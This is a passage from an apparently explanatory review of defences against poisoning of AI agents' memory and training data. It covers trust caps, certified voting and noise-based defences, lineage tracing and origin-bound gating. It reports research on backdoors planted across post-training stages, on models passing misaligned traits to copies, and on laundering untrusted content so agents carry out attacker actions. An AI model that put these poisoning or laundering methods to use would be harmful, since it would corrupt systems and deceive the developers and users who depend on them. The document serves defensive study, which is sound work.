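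The results suggest that the quota would have to be small. A quota of three places in 15 would have changed nothing, because the attack used exactly three false memories for each question. A quota of one would have kept out two of them, but the third would probably have taken the place ahead of any honest untrusted memory. A quota limits how much untrusted text the agent reads, but a single false record may be enough to change what the agent does.

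A quota also does not limit the effect over many tasks. Suppose the agent acts on one false record and stores the result as its own experience. If the store gives the agent's own records a higher trust level, the false claim no longer counts towards the quota when the agent retrieves it later. False content would then build up in the trusted part of the store even though each prompt stayed within the quota.

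Karunanidhi published a failure of the company's own default setting, which counts in the study's favour. Still, all the results come from one memory system, one retrieval model and one question-answering model. The memories were also personal facts, so an agent that chooses actions based on past attempts might respond differently.

### Capping what a channel can prove

Some memories combine observations into one estimate before the agent reads anything. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new observation changes those probabilities according to its reliability r:

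r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

Taking the minimum stops an attacker from gaining trust by phrasing false claims confidently. The component that scored wording gave confidently phrased false claims a reliability of 0.96 and hedged ones 0.25. Under this rule, a claim on a web page cannot score above the trust level for web pages, however confident its wording.

If there are two possible values, an observation multiplies the odds of the value it reports by r / (1 − r). A channel with a trust of 0.2 multiplies them by at most 0.25, so each time an attacker repeats a claim through it, the claimed value becomes less likely. At 0.5 an observation has no effect. Above 0.5 each repetition makes the value more likely, and enough repetitions will overturn any belief.

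Singh simulated a belief that rested on four trusted observations and added up to 50 false ones from a channel with a trust of 0.2. The false observations never changed the belief in 400 trials. With 50 false observations, a majority vote and a memory that kept the latest value both failed every time. The defence failed once channel trust exceeded about 0.55, because it caps the weight of each observation but not their total weight. For example, if the four trusted observations each had a reliability of 0.9 and the initial odds were even, the odds in favour of the true value would be 6,561 to 1. Reversing them would take 44 false observations at a trust of 0.55, or 22 at 0.6. The trust level above which an observation counts as evidence for the value it reports falls from a half with two possible values to a third with three, so 0.5 is not a safe trust level in general.

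The test was synthetic, and Singh supplied the trust levels instead of having the system work them out. The defence failed completely when the false claims passed through a trusted tool and took on its trust level. It worked again only when the claims kept the trust level of their original source, which would require tracking that Singh did not build.

### Poison spread over several training stages

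Language models are usually trained in several stages on different data, and developers may set a separate cap for each stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether small amounts of poison at different stages reinforce each other. Their models learned first from demonstrations and then from human preferences between pairs of answers. At both stages, the poison taught the model to comply with harmful requests containing the same trigger phrase.

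In some runs, the second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Poisoned share of refusal demonstrations | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The attacks in the second and third rows did not necessarily use the same number of records, because the percentages refer to different datasets. Sanderson and colleagues nonetheless present them as two ways to use the same poisoning budget. The gain from 92.8% to 100% is modest, and the last row shows that a larger total amount of poison can be less effective if too little of it is in the preference data.

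The other runs, which provide stronger evidence, used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and then trains the policy to score well on it. Poisoning 2% of the refusal demonstrations had almost no effect after PPO on clean preference pairs, and neither did poisoning 5% of the preference pairs when the demonstrations were clean. Combining the two attacks produced an effective backdoor in the larger models. The paper's text describes the smallest model as entirely resistant, but a caption attributes results from a successful combined attack to it.

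Sanderson and colleagues' results show how capping an issuer's influence separately in each dataset could fail, although they did not test such caps. A limit of 1% per issuer in each dataset would have allowed the combination of poisoned demonstrations and preferences that succeeded every time with DPO. Testing each stage's poison alone would also have been misleading, because clean preference training made the backdoor from the demonstrations seem to disappear. Developers could instead cap each issuer's total across all stages, though an attacker could evade this by using a different identity at each stage.

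The stages don't always reinforce each other. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, the later poison dominated. A clean DPO stage between the demonstrations and PPO also suppressed most of the earlier backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it.

### Unusual records that are right

The cap limits an honest discovery as much as it limits an attack. If the 27 patch successes in the incident example were genuine because one issuer had a better patching tool, equal averages would still put patching at 0.545, and the operator would keep rolling back.

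Clipping has a similar effect on policies trained by imitation. If a policy gives the demonstrated action a probability p, the gradient with respect to the score that separates two actions has length 1 − p. The length is 0.05 for a routine demonstration with p = 0.95 and 0.98 for a rare but correct response with p = 0.02. A limit of 0.1 would leave the routine record's gradient unchanged and shrink the rare one's by about 90%. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned gradients were relatively larger when a model had already learned the clean data, and a true record of a new kind of failure would stand out for the same reason. The policy might still learn the rare response over many passes, but it would have the same chance to learn a false one.

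Limiting a source's influence can reduce accuracy when its records are correct. Singh found that average accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, and to 21% in the noisiest cases. FoolsGold also penalised an honest client in a test on network attacks, where some attack types had as few as five examples, and the model became worse at recognising that client's data.

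Developers could exempt rare situations from the cap, but these are also where other records are least likely to contradict an issuer of false records. It is safer to keep the cap and flag any issuer whose records would change the policy's choice if the cap were removed. In the example, the developers could then ask a second team to try the new patching tool on a few low-risk incidents. If the tool works, that team's records provide independent evidence, and the developers can raise the cap for that tool without raising it for the issuer's other records.

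## Guarantees against a bounded number of bad records

Tests of influence caps measure how well a defence holds against the attacks the testers tried, and a better attack may exist. In the incident example, an attacker who adds only false patching successes needs 27 records to make patching look better than rolling back, and one who adds only false rollback failures needs 25. An attacker who mixes the two needs only 20, because nine false successes raise patching's success rate to 29 of 49 (0.5918) and 11 false failures lower the rate for rolling back to 42 of 71 (0.5915).

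Nineteen added records can never be enough. If x of them are false successes and the rest are false failures, patching wins only when

(20 + x) / (40 + x) > 42 / (79 − x)

This simplifies to x² − 17x + 100 < 0, which no value of x satisfies. The table therefore has a certificate, a proof that the operator's choice stays the same whatever an attacker does with up to 19 added records. The proof doesn't require identifying the false records or predicting the attack. But a certificate holds only for the kind of change it covers. If the attacker can relabel outcomes, the same table tolerates only eight changes.

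A neural network has no such simple formula. One way to get a certificate for it is to train many separate policies on sets of records that don't overlap, so that each record affects only one policy. Another is to add enough noise during training that no single record has much effect.

### Keeping the action or keeping the reward

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines two certificates for offline RL. An action certificate guarantees that the policy will choose the same action in a given state after any poisoning up to a stated size. This suits states where one wrong action could be disastrous, such as when a car has to brake for a pedestrian. A reward certificate guarantees a minimum total reward over a whole attempt. Neither certificate implies the other, because poisoning might change many unimportant actions with almost no loss of reward, or leave 99% of actions unchanged and cause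 a crash through the other 1%.

Both certificates measure poisoning by the number of trajectories that appear in only one of the two datasets, clean or poisoned. Adding or deleting a trajectory counts as one change, and replacing one counts as two. The attacker can put anything in the trajectories it controls.

### From a hash to a margin

COPA first divides the trajectories into partitions, for example 50. It computes a hash of each trajectory, divides the hash by 50 and uses the remainder to choose the partition. For Atari games, the hash is the sum of all the pixel values in the trajectory's frames. Each trajectory's partition depends only on its own content, so adding one trajectory doesn't move any others. If COPA instead assigned trajectories to partitions in order, one insertion near the start would move every later trajectory and could change all 50 partitions.

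COPA then trains a separate policy on each partition. In each state, the 50 policies vote, and the system takes the action with the most votes. Each bad trajectory enters only one partition, so it can change only one policy. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls that policy's vote.

Suppose 34 policies vote to roll back and 16 vote to patch. Each policy that the attacker turns takes a vote from rolling back and gives it to patching, so the margin of 18 shrinks by two. After eight such changes, rolling back still leads by 26 to 24. After nine, the vote is tied at 25. COPA breaks ties by a fixed order of actions, so the certificate is

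K = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. K is 8 in the first case and 9 in the second.

A certificate of eight covers eight added or eight deleted trajectories, but only four replaced ones. A replacement differs in content from the original and may hash to another partition, so removing the original can change one policy and adding the replacement can change a second. The certificate already accounts for an attacker who knows the hash function and aims each bad trajectory at a different partition.

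The definition starts from a clean dataset, which a developer who suspects poisoning does not have, but the guarantee also holds starting from the possibly poisoned dataset. If the policies trained on that dataset vote 34 to 16, any dataset within eight changes of it would have led to the same action. That includes the clean dataset, provided the attacker made no more than eight changes. A developer could therefore calculate the certificate while the system runs and pass the decision to a person when the margin is small. This would work even in a state that contains a backdoor's trigger, without anyone knowing what the trigger is.

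### Partitioning by issuer

COPA's count offers little protection against an issuer that submits thousands of trajectories, because those trajectories can reach every partition. A developer could instead assign records by hashing the issuer's verified identity, which would put all of an issuer's records in the same partition. The 34–16 vote would then tolerate eight dishonest issuers, however many records each one sent. An existing issuer that turned dishonest would count as one change, not two, because its records would stay in the same partition.

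The incident example has only ten issuers, so each could have its own policy. Suppose eight of them recorded four successful rollbacks in six attempts and the other two recorded five in six, which gives the total of 42. All ten recorded a success rate of 0.50 for patching, so the vote is 10 to 0 for rolling back. If four issuers turned dishonest, rolling back would still win 6 to 4. If the issuers' success rates were instead averaged with equal weight, two dishonest issuers could reverse the decision. By reporting that every patch worked and every rollback failed, they would raise the average for patching to 0.60 and lower the average for rolling back to below 0.57. Voting is more robust here because each issuer gets only one vote, however extreme the success rate it reports.

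A policy trained on one issuer's records learns only from the situations that issuer recorded. If only one of ten issuers has recorded network failures, the other nine policies have no training data on them, and their votes could overrule the one policy that does. Sybil identities would also break the guarantee, since each one could land in a different partition.

### Adding votes from earlier steps

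Wu and colleagues call the simplest voting rule PARL. It uses only the votes for the current state, so its certificate is small wherever the policies disagree. In the game Breakout, for example, the moment the ball reaches the paddle matters far more than most others, and an attacker needs to change only that decision. Their second rule, TPARL, adds up the votes over a fixed number of recent steps, on the assumption that an action that is good now was probably also good a moment ago.

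In the paper's example, six policies split 3–3 on the current step. PARL breaks the tie in favor of the first action, and one changed vote would reverse the choice. TPARL counts votes over the last seven steps, where the first action leads 36 to 6. If an attacker switched two policies' votes to the second action for the whole window, the first action would still lead 22 to 20, so TPARL tolerates two corrupted policies. Some policies can do more damage than others, because a policy that already votes for the runner-up has fewer votes left to switch. TPARL's certificate therefore ranks the policies by how far each could move the margin and counts how many an attacker would need to reverse the choice.

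The third rule, DPARL, chooses the window length with the largest average margin at each step. In the example, it chooses a window of eight steps but tolerates only one change. By corrupting two policies, an attacker could give the current step alone the largest average margin, and DPARL would then use only that step.

### Searching for the lowest reward

To certify a minimum reward, COPA searches the paths that changed actions could lead to. With no poisoning, the minimum is the reward the policy earns. COPA then raises the number of changes to the training data until an attacker could force a different action somewhere along the policy's path. It follows that action into new states, works out which actions an attacker could force there, and continues until it has explored every path. The lowest reward on any of them is the new minimum.

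With more than two actions, comparing pairs of actions would overstate what the attacker can do. If 50 policies split 20–20–10 among three actions, switching five policies from one leader to the third action would close the gap of ten between them. But the third action has to beat both leaders, which takes at least seven switches. PARL's calculation accounts for this exactly. For TPARL, Wu and colleagues prove that finding the exact set of possible actions is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They therefore use a larger set, which keeps the certificate valid but may make it lower than necessary. It is not known whether an exact calculation is possible for DPARL.

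The search works only if the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. The number of paths can also grow exponentially with the length of the attempt, so Wu and colleagues searched only the first 400 steps of the road-crossing game Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. They covered all 30 steps of Highway, a driving simulation. In a real service failure or a robot's attempt to fold cloth, the same actions could lead to different results, and there would be too many paths to search.

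### COPA's results in three environments

The table gives average scores with clean data and, in parentheses, the number of trajectory changes a step tolerated on average. All COPA policies used 50 partitions and the standard algorithm DQN. TPARL's window was four steps, and DPARL's was at most five.

| Environment | One policy trained on all data | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 (16.8) | 11.7 (17.2) | 11.9 (16.9) |
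| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 (2.1) | 15.0 (1.9) | 45.0 (1.6) |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 (7.2) | 13.4 (6.3) | 22.5 (6.3) |

Freeway has the largest certificates mainly because it is easy. The right move is nearly always forward, so the policies rarely disagree, and earlier votes are a good guide to the current step. In Breakout and Highway, the right action changes often, and adding earlier votes lowered both the scores and the certificates. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, and the single policy's standard deviation was larger than its average, so the drop from 97.6 to 60.3 is less certain.

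Increasing the number of partitions from 30 to 50 raised PARL's average certificate in all three environments without lowering the scores. In Freeway, for example, the average certificate rose from 9.9 to 16.8. The datasets were large enough to allow this. The Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, or about 2,400 for each of the 50 policies.

The certificates also cover only a small fraction of a dataset that size. Even if all 50 policies agree, 25 changes can produce a tie, so the certificate can never exceed 25, however much data there is. In Freeway, the largest certificate covered about 0.02% of the trajectories. To tolerate changes to 1% of them, COPA would need more than 2,400 partitions with about 50 trajectories each, and policies trained on so little data might not choose useful actions.

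Partitioning also requires more computation. Each of the 50 policies trained for as long as the single policy did, and playing Freeway with DPARL took 79 seconds per run instead of 2.5. But removing a bad record later means retraining only one of the 50 policies.

### Limiting each record's effect with noise

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach. It uses differential privacy, which was developed to protect people whose data appears in a dataset. An algorithm is differentially private if its output would be almost the same without any one person's record. The output therefore reveals little about that person, and a false record can change it only slightly.

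Training here includes random noise, so it can produce many different policies from the same data. It is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible policies,

P(training on D gives a policy in S) ≤ e^λ · P(training on D′ gives a policy in S) + δ

The parameter λ limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely. When δ = 0, λ grows in proportion to the number of changed records, so eight changes could make an outcome up to 2.2 times as likely.

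The defence has two versions. An attacker who interferes while a robot or agent is collecting data can affect the rest of that attempt, so the first version measures an attack by the number of trajectories changed. It trains briefly on each sampled trajectory, clips the resulting change to the model's weights, averages these changes and adds noise. An attacker who edits the log afterwards can alter individual steps without affecting the rest, so the second version measures an attack by the number of transitions changed. It clips gradients and adds noise to them.

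For the reward certificate, let J be the average total reward of policies trained on the clean data, and let b be the highest possible total. Rewards cannot be negative in the basic version. After poisoning within the limit, the average is at least

e^(−λ) · (J − bδ)

where λ and δ now cover all the permitted changes together. If J is 80 out of 100, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the minimum is 48.5. Unlike COPA's search, this calculation does not need to know where each action leads. It therefore also works when outcomes are random or actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies. It guarantees an average over possible training runs, however, so an individual run could do worse.

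The action certificate compares how often training produces a policy that prefers each action. Suppose the policy prefers rolling back in 90% of training runs and patching in 10%. If δ is zero, poisoning can lower the share for rolling back to no less than 0.9e^(−λ) and raise the share for patching to no more than 0.1e^λ. Rolling back remains more common as long as λ is below 1.10. If each changed record adds 0.1 to λ, the certificate covers up to ten changed records.

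Liu and colleagues estimate the true shares by training 50 policies, allowing only a 0.1% chance of error. Because they allow so little error, even a unanimous vote by the 50 policies, with three actions to choose from, proves only that the true share is above about 85%. For the reward certificate, they play ten games with each policy and treat the scores as 500 independent samples. But games played by the same policy are not fully independent, so if the policies differ much in quality, the estimate is less certain than the calculation implies.

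### Gains over COPA, and what they cost

Liu and colleagues compared the two defences on datasets of two million transitions, using DQN and COPA's PARL rule with 50 partitions. For a fair comparison, they looked for noise levels at which their policies scored about as well as COPA's on clean data. The first two rows for each game below come from that comparison, and the others show results with less noise.

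| Game and defence | Average score | Changed trajectories tolerated, average step | Changed trajectories tolerated, best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none certified | none certified |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout, noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
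| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none certified | none certified |

The paper's claim of certificates about five times larger refers to the best step. The average across steps grew by a similar factor in Freeway, but only from 6.6 to 7.6 in Breakout, so for most of the harder game the new defence offers little more than COPA. Breakout also had the smallest certificates in the COPA paper.

Another headline comparison is harder to interpret. For Freeway, Liu and colleagues report that their defence certifies that the policy loses less than half its reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. Their Freeway dataset has only 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one, so COPA's figure presumably refers to its original 121,892 trajectories. If so, the defences tolerate about 70 and about ten poisoned trajectories respectively, a sevenfold difference, although the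 ratio of the percentages is almost 900. The two certificates also cover different things, since COPA's applies to the first 400 steps of one game and the newer one to the average reward over whole games.

The noise lowers scores even without an attack. In Freeway, the score fell from 20.1 to 16.0 at the highest noise level. In Breakout, the score of a policy trained with another algorithm, C51, fell from 389.3 to 102.7.

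Training adds noise thousands of times, and the size of a certificate depends on how tightly the proof bounds the total privacy loss, as well as on the amount of noise. At the same noise level in Freeway, the average certificate was 58.7 trajectories with Rényi differential privacy and 0.7 with the standard method. A small certificate may therefore result from a weak proof rather than a vulnerable policy.

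Liu and colleagues also attacked their policies on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With clean data, the policies scored 87.0 at the noise level used. When the researchers reversed the sign of every reward in 20% of the trajectories, the average score fell to 61.0, far above the certified minimum of 23.2. Random rewards lowered it only to 75.9. These scores may be so far above the minimum because the certificate is loose, the attacks were weak, or both. The researchers did not search for the most damaging trajectories to change, so the true worst case could be well below 61.0.

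### The best that any offline learner can do

Neither COPA nor the noise-based defence establishes how good a policy could be when some of its data is false. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study that limit in a simplified setting called a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP. It describes each state and action by a list of d known numbers, φ(s, a). Expected rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these numbers:

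expected reward = φ(s, a) · θ

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

The learner must estimate the unknown weights θ and μ from the log. An ordinary table is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs.

The attacker inspects the log and replaces a fraction ε of its transitions with anything it likes. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably find a policy whose total reward is closer to the best possible than

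Ω(dHε)

where H is the number of steps in an attempt and Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The limit holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, and collecting more data does not remove it, because the false share grows with the log.

The number of features matters because an attacker can put all its false records in one place. Suppose a log has 1,000 records, with 50 for each of 20 situation-action pairs (d = 20). If 1% of the log is false (ε = 0.01), the attacker controls ten records. Spreading them evenly would hardly change any estimate, but putting them all in one pair makes 20% of that pair's records false, which is d × ε. That can raise the action's estimated success rate from 0.50 to 0.70, and the learner cannot tell whether the action really is that good. With 100 pairs, each would have only ten records, so the attacker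 could replace all the evidence for one of them.

This result differs from those for simpler statistical problems, where robust methods can estimate the averages of many quantities at once with an error that does not grow with the number of quantities. An offline learner in effect has a separate estimation problem for each situation and action, and a mixed log lets the attacker choose one and ruin it by concentrating the bad records there. The false clients that Fung and colleagues tested benefited from the same concentration.

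Zhang and colleagues also propose an algorithm whose loss comes close to the lower bound in some conditions. It estimates action values backwards from the last step, using robust regression, which tolerates outliers, instead of ordinary regression at each step. If the log covers every feature well, the algorithm does not need to know ε, and its loss grows in proportion to dε, as in the lower bound, but depends more steeply on H.

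When a log has gaps, as most do, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value of actions with little evidence. The bound on the loss then grows with √ε, where ε is the fraction of contaminated records, so 1% contamination contributes a factor of 0.1. The bound applies only relative to policies whose actions the log covers, and setting the penalty requires knowing ε or an upper limit on it.

Ye and colleagues extended this theory in 2023 from linear models to general classes of functions, using a technique called uncertainty weighting. When the learner fits its value estimates, it gives less weight to transitions whose state and action it is more uncertain about. A false record has the most influence where there is little other evidence, and the weighting reduces its influence there, but it does the same to an honest record of a rare failure. The method still needs a limit on the total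 corruption.

Liu and colleagues criticise such theoretical bounds because the bounds measure the distance to a best possible policy that nobody has in practice. The bounds show what makes poisoning hard to resist, but a developer cannot use them to determine how many bad records a particular trained policy can tolerate.

### When nobody knows how much is false

Zhang and colleagues prove that when the log has gaps, an algorithm needs to know ε, the fraction of records that may have been altered. Suppose 1% of a large log concerns one action, and every one of those records is a success. The other 99% concern a second action that succeeded half the time. If the log is clean, the first action always works. But an attacker who can alter 1% of the log could produce the same records for an action that never works, by relabelling every failure as a success.

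A learner that does well on clean data has to choose the first action, since that action is better if the log is clean. In the other case, where the log is corrupted, that choice loses half the available reward. A log ten times as large does not help if the proportions stay the same.

Developers therefore need a reason to believe that the number of bad records won't exceed the certified number. Rate limits can provide one. With a limit of three trajectories a week per key, an attacker with one stolen key would need three weeks to exceed a certificate of eight. But the attacks on language models by Guo and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues used 200 and 250 poisoned items, far more than COPA's maximum of 25 with 50 policies. The malicious opponent in *Fox in the Henhouse* could have affected almost every trajectory. The certificates would cover its misleading records even though they are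 accurate, but only if there were few of them.

In these definitions, "clean" data means the data as it was before the attack, including any honest errors. A certificate for a policy trained on data as faulty as Zhu and Kang's BIRD sample would guarantee that poisoning could not change the policy's actions much, whether or not those actions were good. A policy that always moves forward in Freeway does not depend on its records, so no amount of poisoning would change it. Comparing certificates therefore makes sense only between policies with similar clean scores.

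The incident table's certificate of 19 has the same limitation. If the ten issuers' records are out of date and patching now works better, the certificate protects the wrong choice. It also holds against accurate records, so 19 true reports of successful patches and failed rollbacks would not be enough to correct that choice.

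## Tracing and quarantining what was derived from a bad record

A certificate covers only a limited number of bad records. If more get in, deleting them after the policy has acted on them does not undo their effects. An agent may already have summarised them, written skills based on them and collected new records because of them. To find this material, developers need each record's lineage, the chain of links to everything derived from it. They can then quarantine the suspect items by keeping them in storage but barring them from training and retrieval.

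### Following the 27 false patches

Suppose the developers in the incident example rebuild the table after every 50 incidents. The 27 false successes have raised patching's success rate to 0.701, so the operator patches the next 50 faults, and 25 of those patches work. It also writes ten summaries that repeat the false claim, and each is counted in the table as another successful patch. The table now contains 82 successes in 127 patching records, a rate of 0.646. That is below the 0.70 for rolling back, so the operator would switch to rolling back after the next rebuild even if nobody noticed the attack. But it would already have had about ten more failures than if it had rolled back every time, and the table would still contain the false records.

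Deleting only the 27 originals leaves patching with 55 successes in 100 attempts. Deleting the ten summaries as well leaves 45 in 90, or 50%, which is the rate in the honest records. The operator would roll back in either case. But if rolling back worked only 52% of the time, leaving the ten summaries in would be enough to keep the operator patching.

A lineage graph makes the summaries easy to find. Its nodes are records, summaries, skills and policy versions, and each arrow points from an item to something derived from it. Training adds an arrow from every record in the dataset to the new policy version. When that version chooses an action, the record of the attempt gets an arrow from it. A summary gets an arrow from everything in the agent's prompt when it wrote the summary. The graph also has to include full trajectories, because an agent can infer a deleted faulty rule again from an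 old trajectory, as in the error reproduction that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou described.

With the graph in place, the developers can proceed as follows:

1. Mark the 27 false records and check everything else signed with the same key.
2. Follow the arrows to the policy version trained on those records, then to its 50 patches and ten summaries, and continue until no new items turn up.
3. Suspend all these items and put the previous policy version back in service.
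4. Review each suspended item against evidence that does not come from the false records.
5. Release the items that hold up, delete the others and rebuild the policy.

Suspension comes before review because an agent could go on copying the false claim while people investigate it.

The hardest step may be finding the first bad record. The damage can appear weeks later, in a task that seems unrelated, so developers may blame the model or the latest input. They might then replace the model but leave the false records in the store, where the new model can read them. Tracing a bad action back through what it was derived from gives developers a list of the records that could have contributed to it. For a policy trained on a large log, that list may include the whole log.

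### False copies and true consequences

The ten summaries and the 50 later patches all derive from the false records, but they need different treatment. The summaries repeat a false claim and add no observations. The patches were real attempts, and half of them worked. Deleting them would leave the success rate among real attempts at 0.50 but reduce the evidence for it from 90 attempts to 40.

True records collected under a corrupted policy can still be misleading, because the policy determined which attempts took place. If the operator had patched only network failures, its records would show how well patching works on those failures, and the table might wrongly apply that rate to every incident. The 50 incidents also produced no new evidence about rolling back. Developers can handle this by labelling each arrow "copied from" if the item may repeat the falsehood, or "collected under" if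 the item's outcome and selection need checking. If the operator judged its own success, reviewers should also compare the recorded outcomes with data from an independent monitoring system.

Text written by a corrupted language model may be unsafe to train on even if its content is accurate or looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They filtered out anything that wasn't a correctly formatted sequence and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Harmful tendencies also passed from a misaligned model to its copies through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

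The trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that when two models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training one on the other's outputs cannot move it away from the other, whatever the inputs. This suggests that statistical patterns specific to the model carry the trait, not the meaning of the text. A content filter would therefore find nothing, but a lineage graph would show that a suspect model wrote the data. In the incident example, developers could keep the outcomes of the 50 patches in a table but exclude the operator's written accounts when training a model that shares the operator's starting weights.

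### MemLineage's signed log and weighted links

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a memory for language-model agents that records each entry's lineage as the agent writes it. Each entry includes the writer's signature, hashes of the source and the prompt, a trust level and a list of parent entries. The trust level is 0 for trusted content, 1 for entries derived from trusted parents, 2 for entries derived from untrusted parents and 3 for external content such as web pages.

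The entries' hashes go into a Merkle log, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry would change the root. To delete an entry, the agent's host adds a tombstone, a marker that names the entry and gives the reason. The original hash stays in the log, so reviewers can still see that the entry existed, and nobody can remove evidence unnoticed.

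Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1. The simplest setting gives a weight of 1 to every entry that was in the agent's prompt. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate how much each parent influenced the new text, or the system can read the weights from the model's attention, which requires access to its internal calculations. The new entry's trust level is then

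trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the developer. A summary of a web page and a trusted note thus gets level 3 if the page's weight exceeds τ. The guarantee follows one link at a time: if every link on a path from an untrusted ancestor exceeds τ, the entry at the end is untrusted too.

The agent can still read untrusted entries. Before the agent takes a sensitive action, such as sending money, a gate checks the entries that support the action and can refuse it, prompt the user or replace an untrusted value with a trusted one. The agent can therefore use a web page to answer a question without the page determining who gets a payment.

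Ouyang and Hou first ran scripted tests of three attacks, all of which succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose author had no registered key. MemLineage stopped all three, including one in which the agent summarised untrusted text and signed the summary itself. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they did not include a language model, whose behaviour could vary.

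In live tests, an agent summarised an external document in one session and read the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model took it, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini. A third model never took the action, even without a defence.

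Ouyang and Hou also tested the gate on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. When they set up the agent to trust whatever its tools returned, all six attacks succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it. Refusing suspect payments let the agent complete two of the six legitimate tasks. Replacing the attacker's values with trusted ones let it complete four. However, those trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, which stood in for a bank's records.

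The scripted attack tests gave every link a weight of 1, so they provide little evidence about how well a language model would estimate weights. A separate calculation used weights that started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each summary, which gave the fifth link a weight of 0.216. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the untrusted label disappeared at that link and the final summary counted as trusted, because MemLineage assigns level 0 when no link exceeds the threshold. Developers who expect long chains of summaries therefore need a low threshold, which will also mark more harmless entries as untrusted.

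### Three ways to launder an origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that defences based on content or derivation links will fail because an attacker can change both. This is laundering, which makes untrusted content appear trusted by passing it through a trusted step. The paper describes three ways to do it:

- Self-summarisation: an agent rewrites untrusted text in its own words, and the link to the source is lost.
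- Tool echo: a trusted tool returns content that the attacker supplied, such as a dashboard that repeats the text of a support ticket.
- Manufactured corroboration: the attacker plants several items that appear to confirm one another.

Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to an item x, and let L be any sequence of these steps. The defence is malleable if, for some item and some sequence,

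D(L(x)) > D(x)

without approval from a genuinely trusted party. Louck proves three results about a simplified memory. A gate that relies on content or on links that laundering can change will allow a forbidden action. Without a record of origin made at the time of writing, such an action is also possible. A gate that fixes authority by origin, and raises it only with independent approval, never allows one.

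These results assume that a monitor correctly labels each item's origin based on the channel it arrived on. They also assume that the attacker cannot forge that label, break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user approves actions. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's false outputs still get a trusted label.

Under the proposed origin-bound rule, anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted however the agent rewrites it. A tool's output is also untrusted if any of its inputs were. An untrusted value can support a sensitive action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user gives one-time approval for that exact action. Two sources that rely on the same upstream data count as one. In a test with three models, counting them this way reduced the success rate of an attack through two related sources from 67% to zero. Compromising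 two independent sources still worked 67% of the time, unless the rule required three.

A program checked the proof for a memory with three slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two approvals. It examined all 3,270 reachable states and found no violation. It also checked that every possible step preserves the safety conditions from any state that satisfies them, including unreachable ones. Louck then argues by hand that the result holds for any number of memories and sessions. The paper states this limit, but a reader could easily take the "machine-checked guarantees" in its title to cover a memory of any size. The check also can't show that a real system labels origins correctly.

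Louck compared defences on eight language models. Without a defence, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time. Scoring the content did not lower that figure, a lineage rule lowered it to 47%, and the origin-bound rule lowered it to zero. A smaller test with three models showed how much depends on what a lineage rule does when a link is missing:

| Rule | Attacks through self-summary | Attacks through tool echo | Legitimate actions allowed when provenance is unclear |
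|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, missing links treated as trusted | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Lineage, missing links treated as untrusted | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Origin-bound | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These tests use Louck's own versions of the lineage rules, not MemLineage itself, and are designed so that summarising removes the link. MemLineage's simplest setting links a new entry to everything the agent has just retrieved, so an ordinary summary would keep its link. Ouyang and Hou agree that their default fails if the link is missing. The disagreement is therefore about how often a system will lose links, which neither paper measures in ordinary use.

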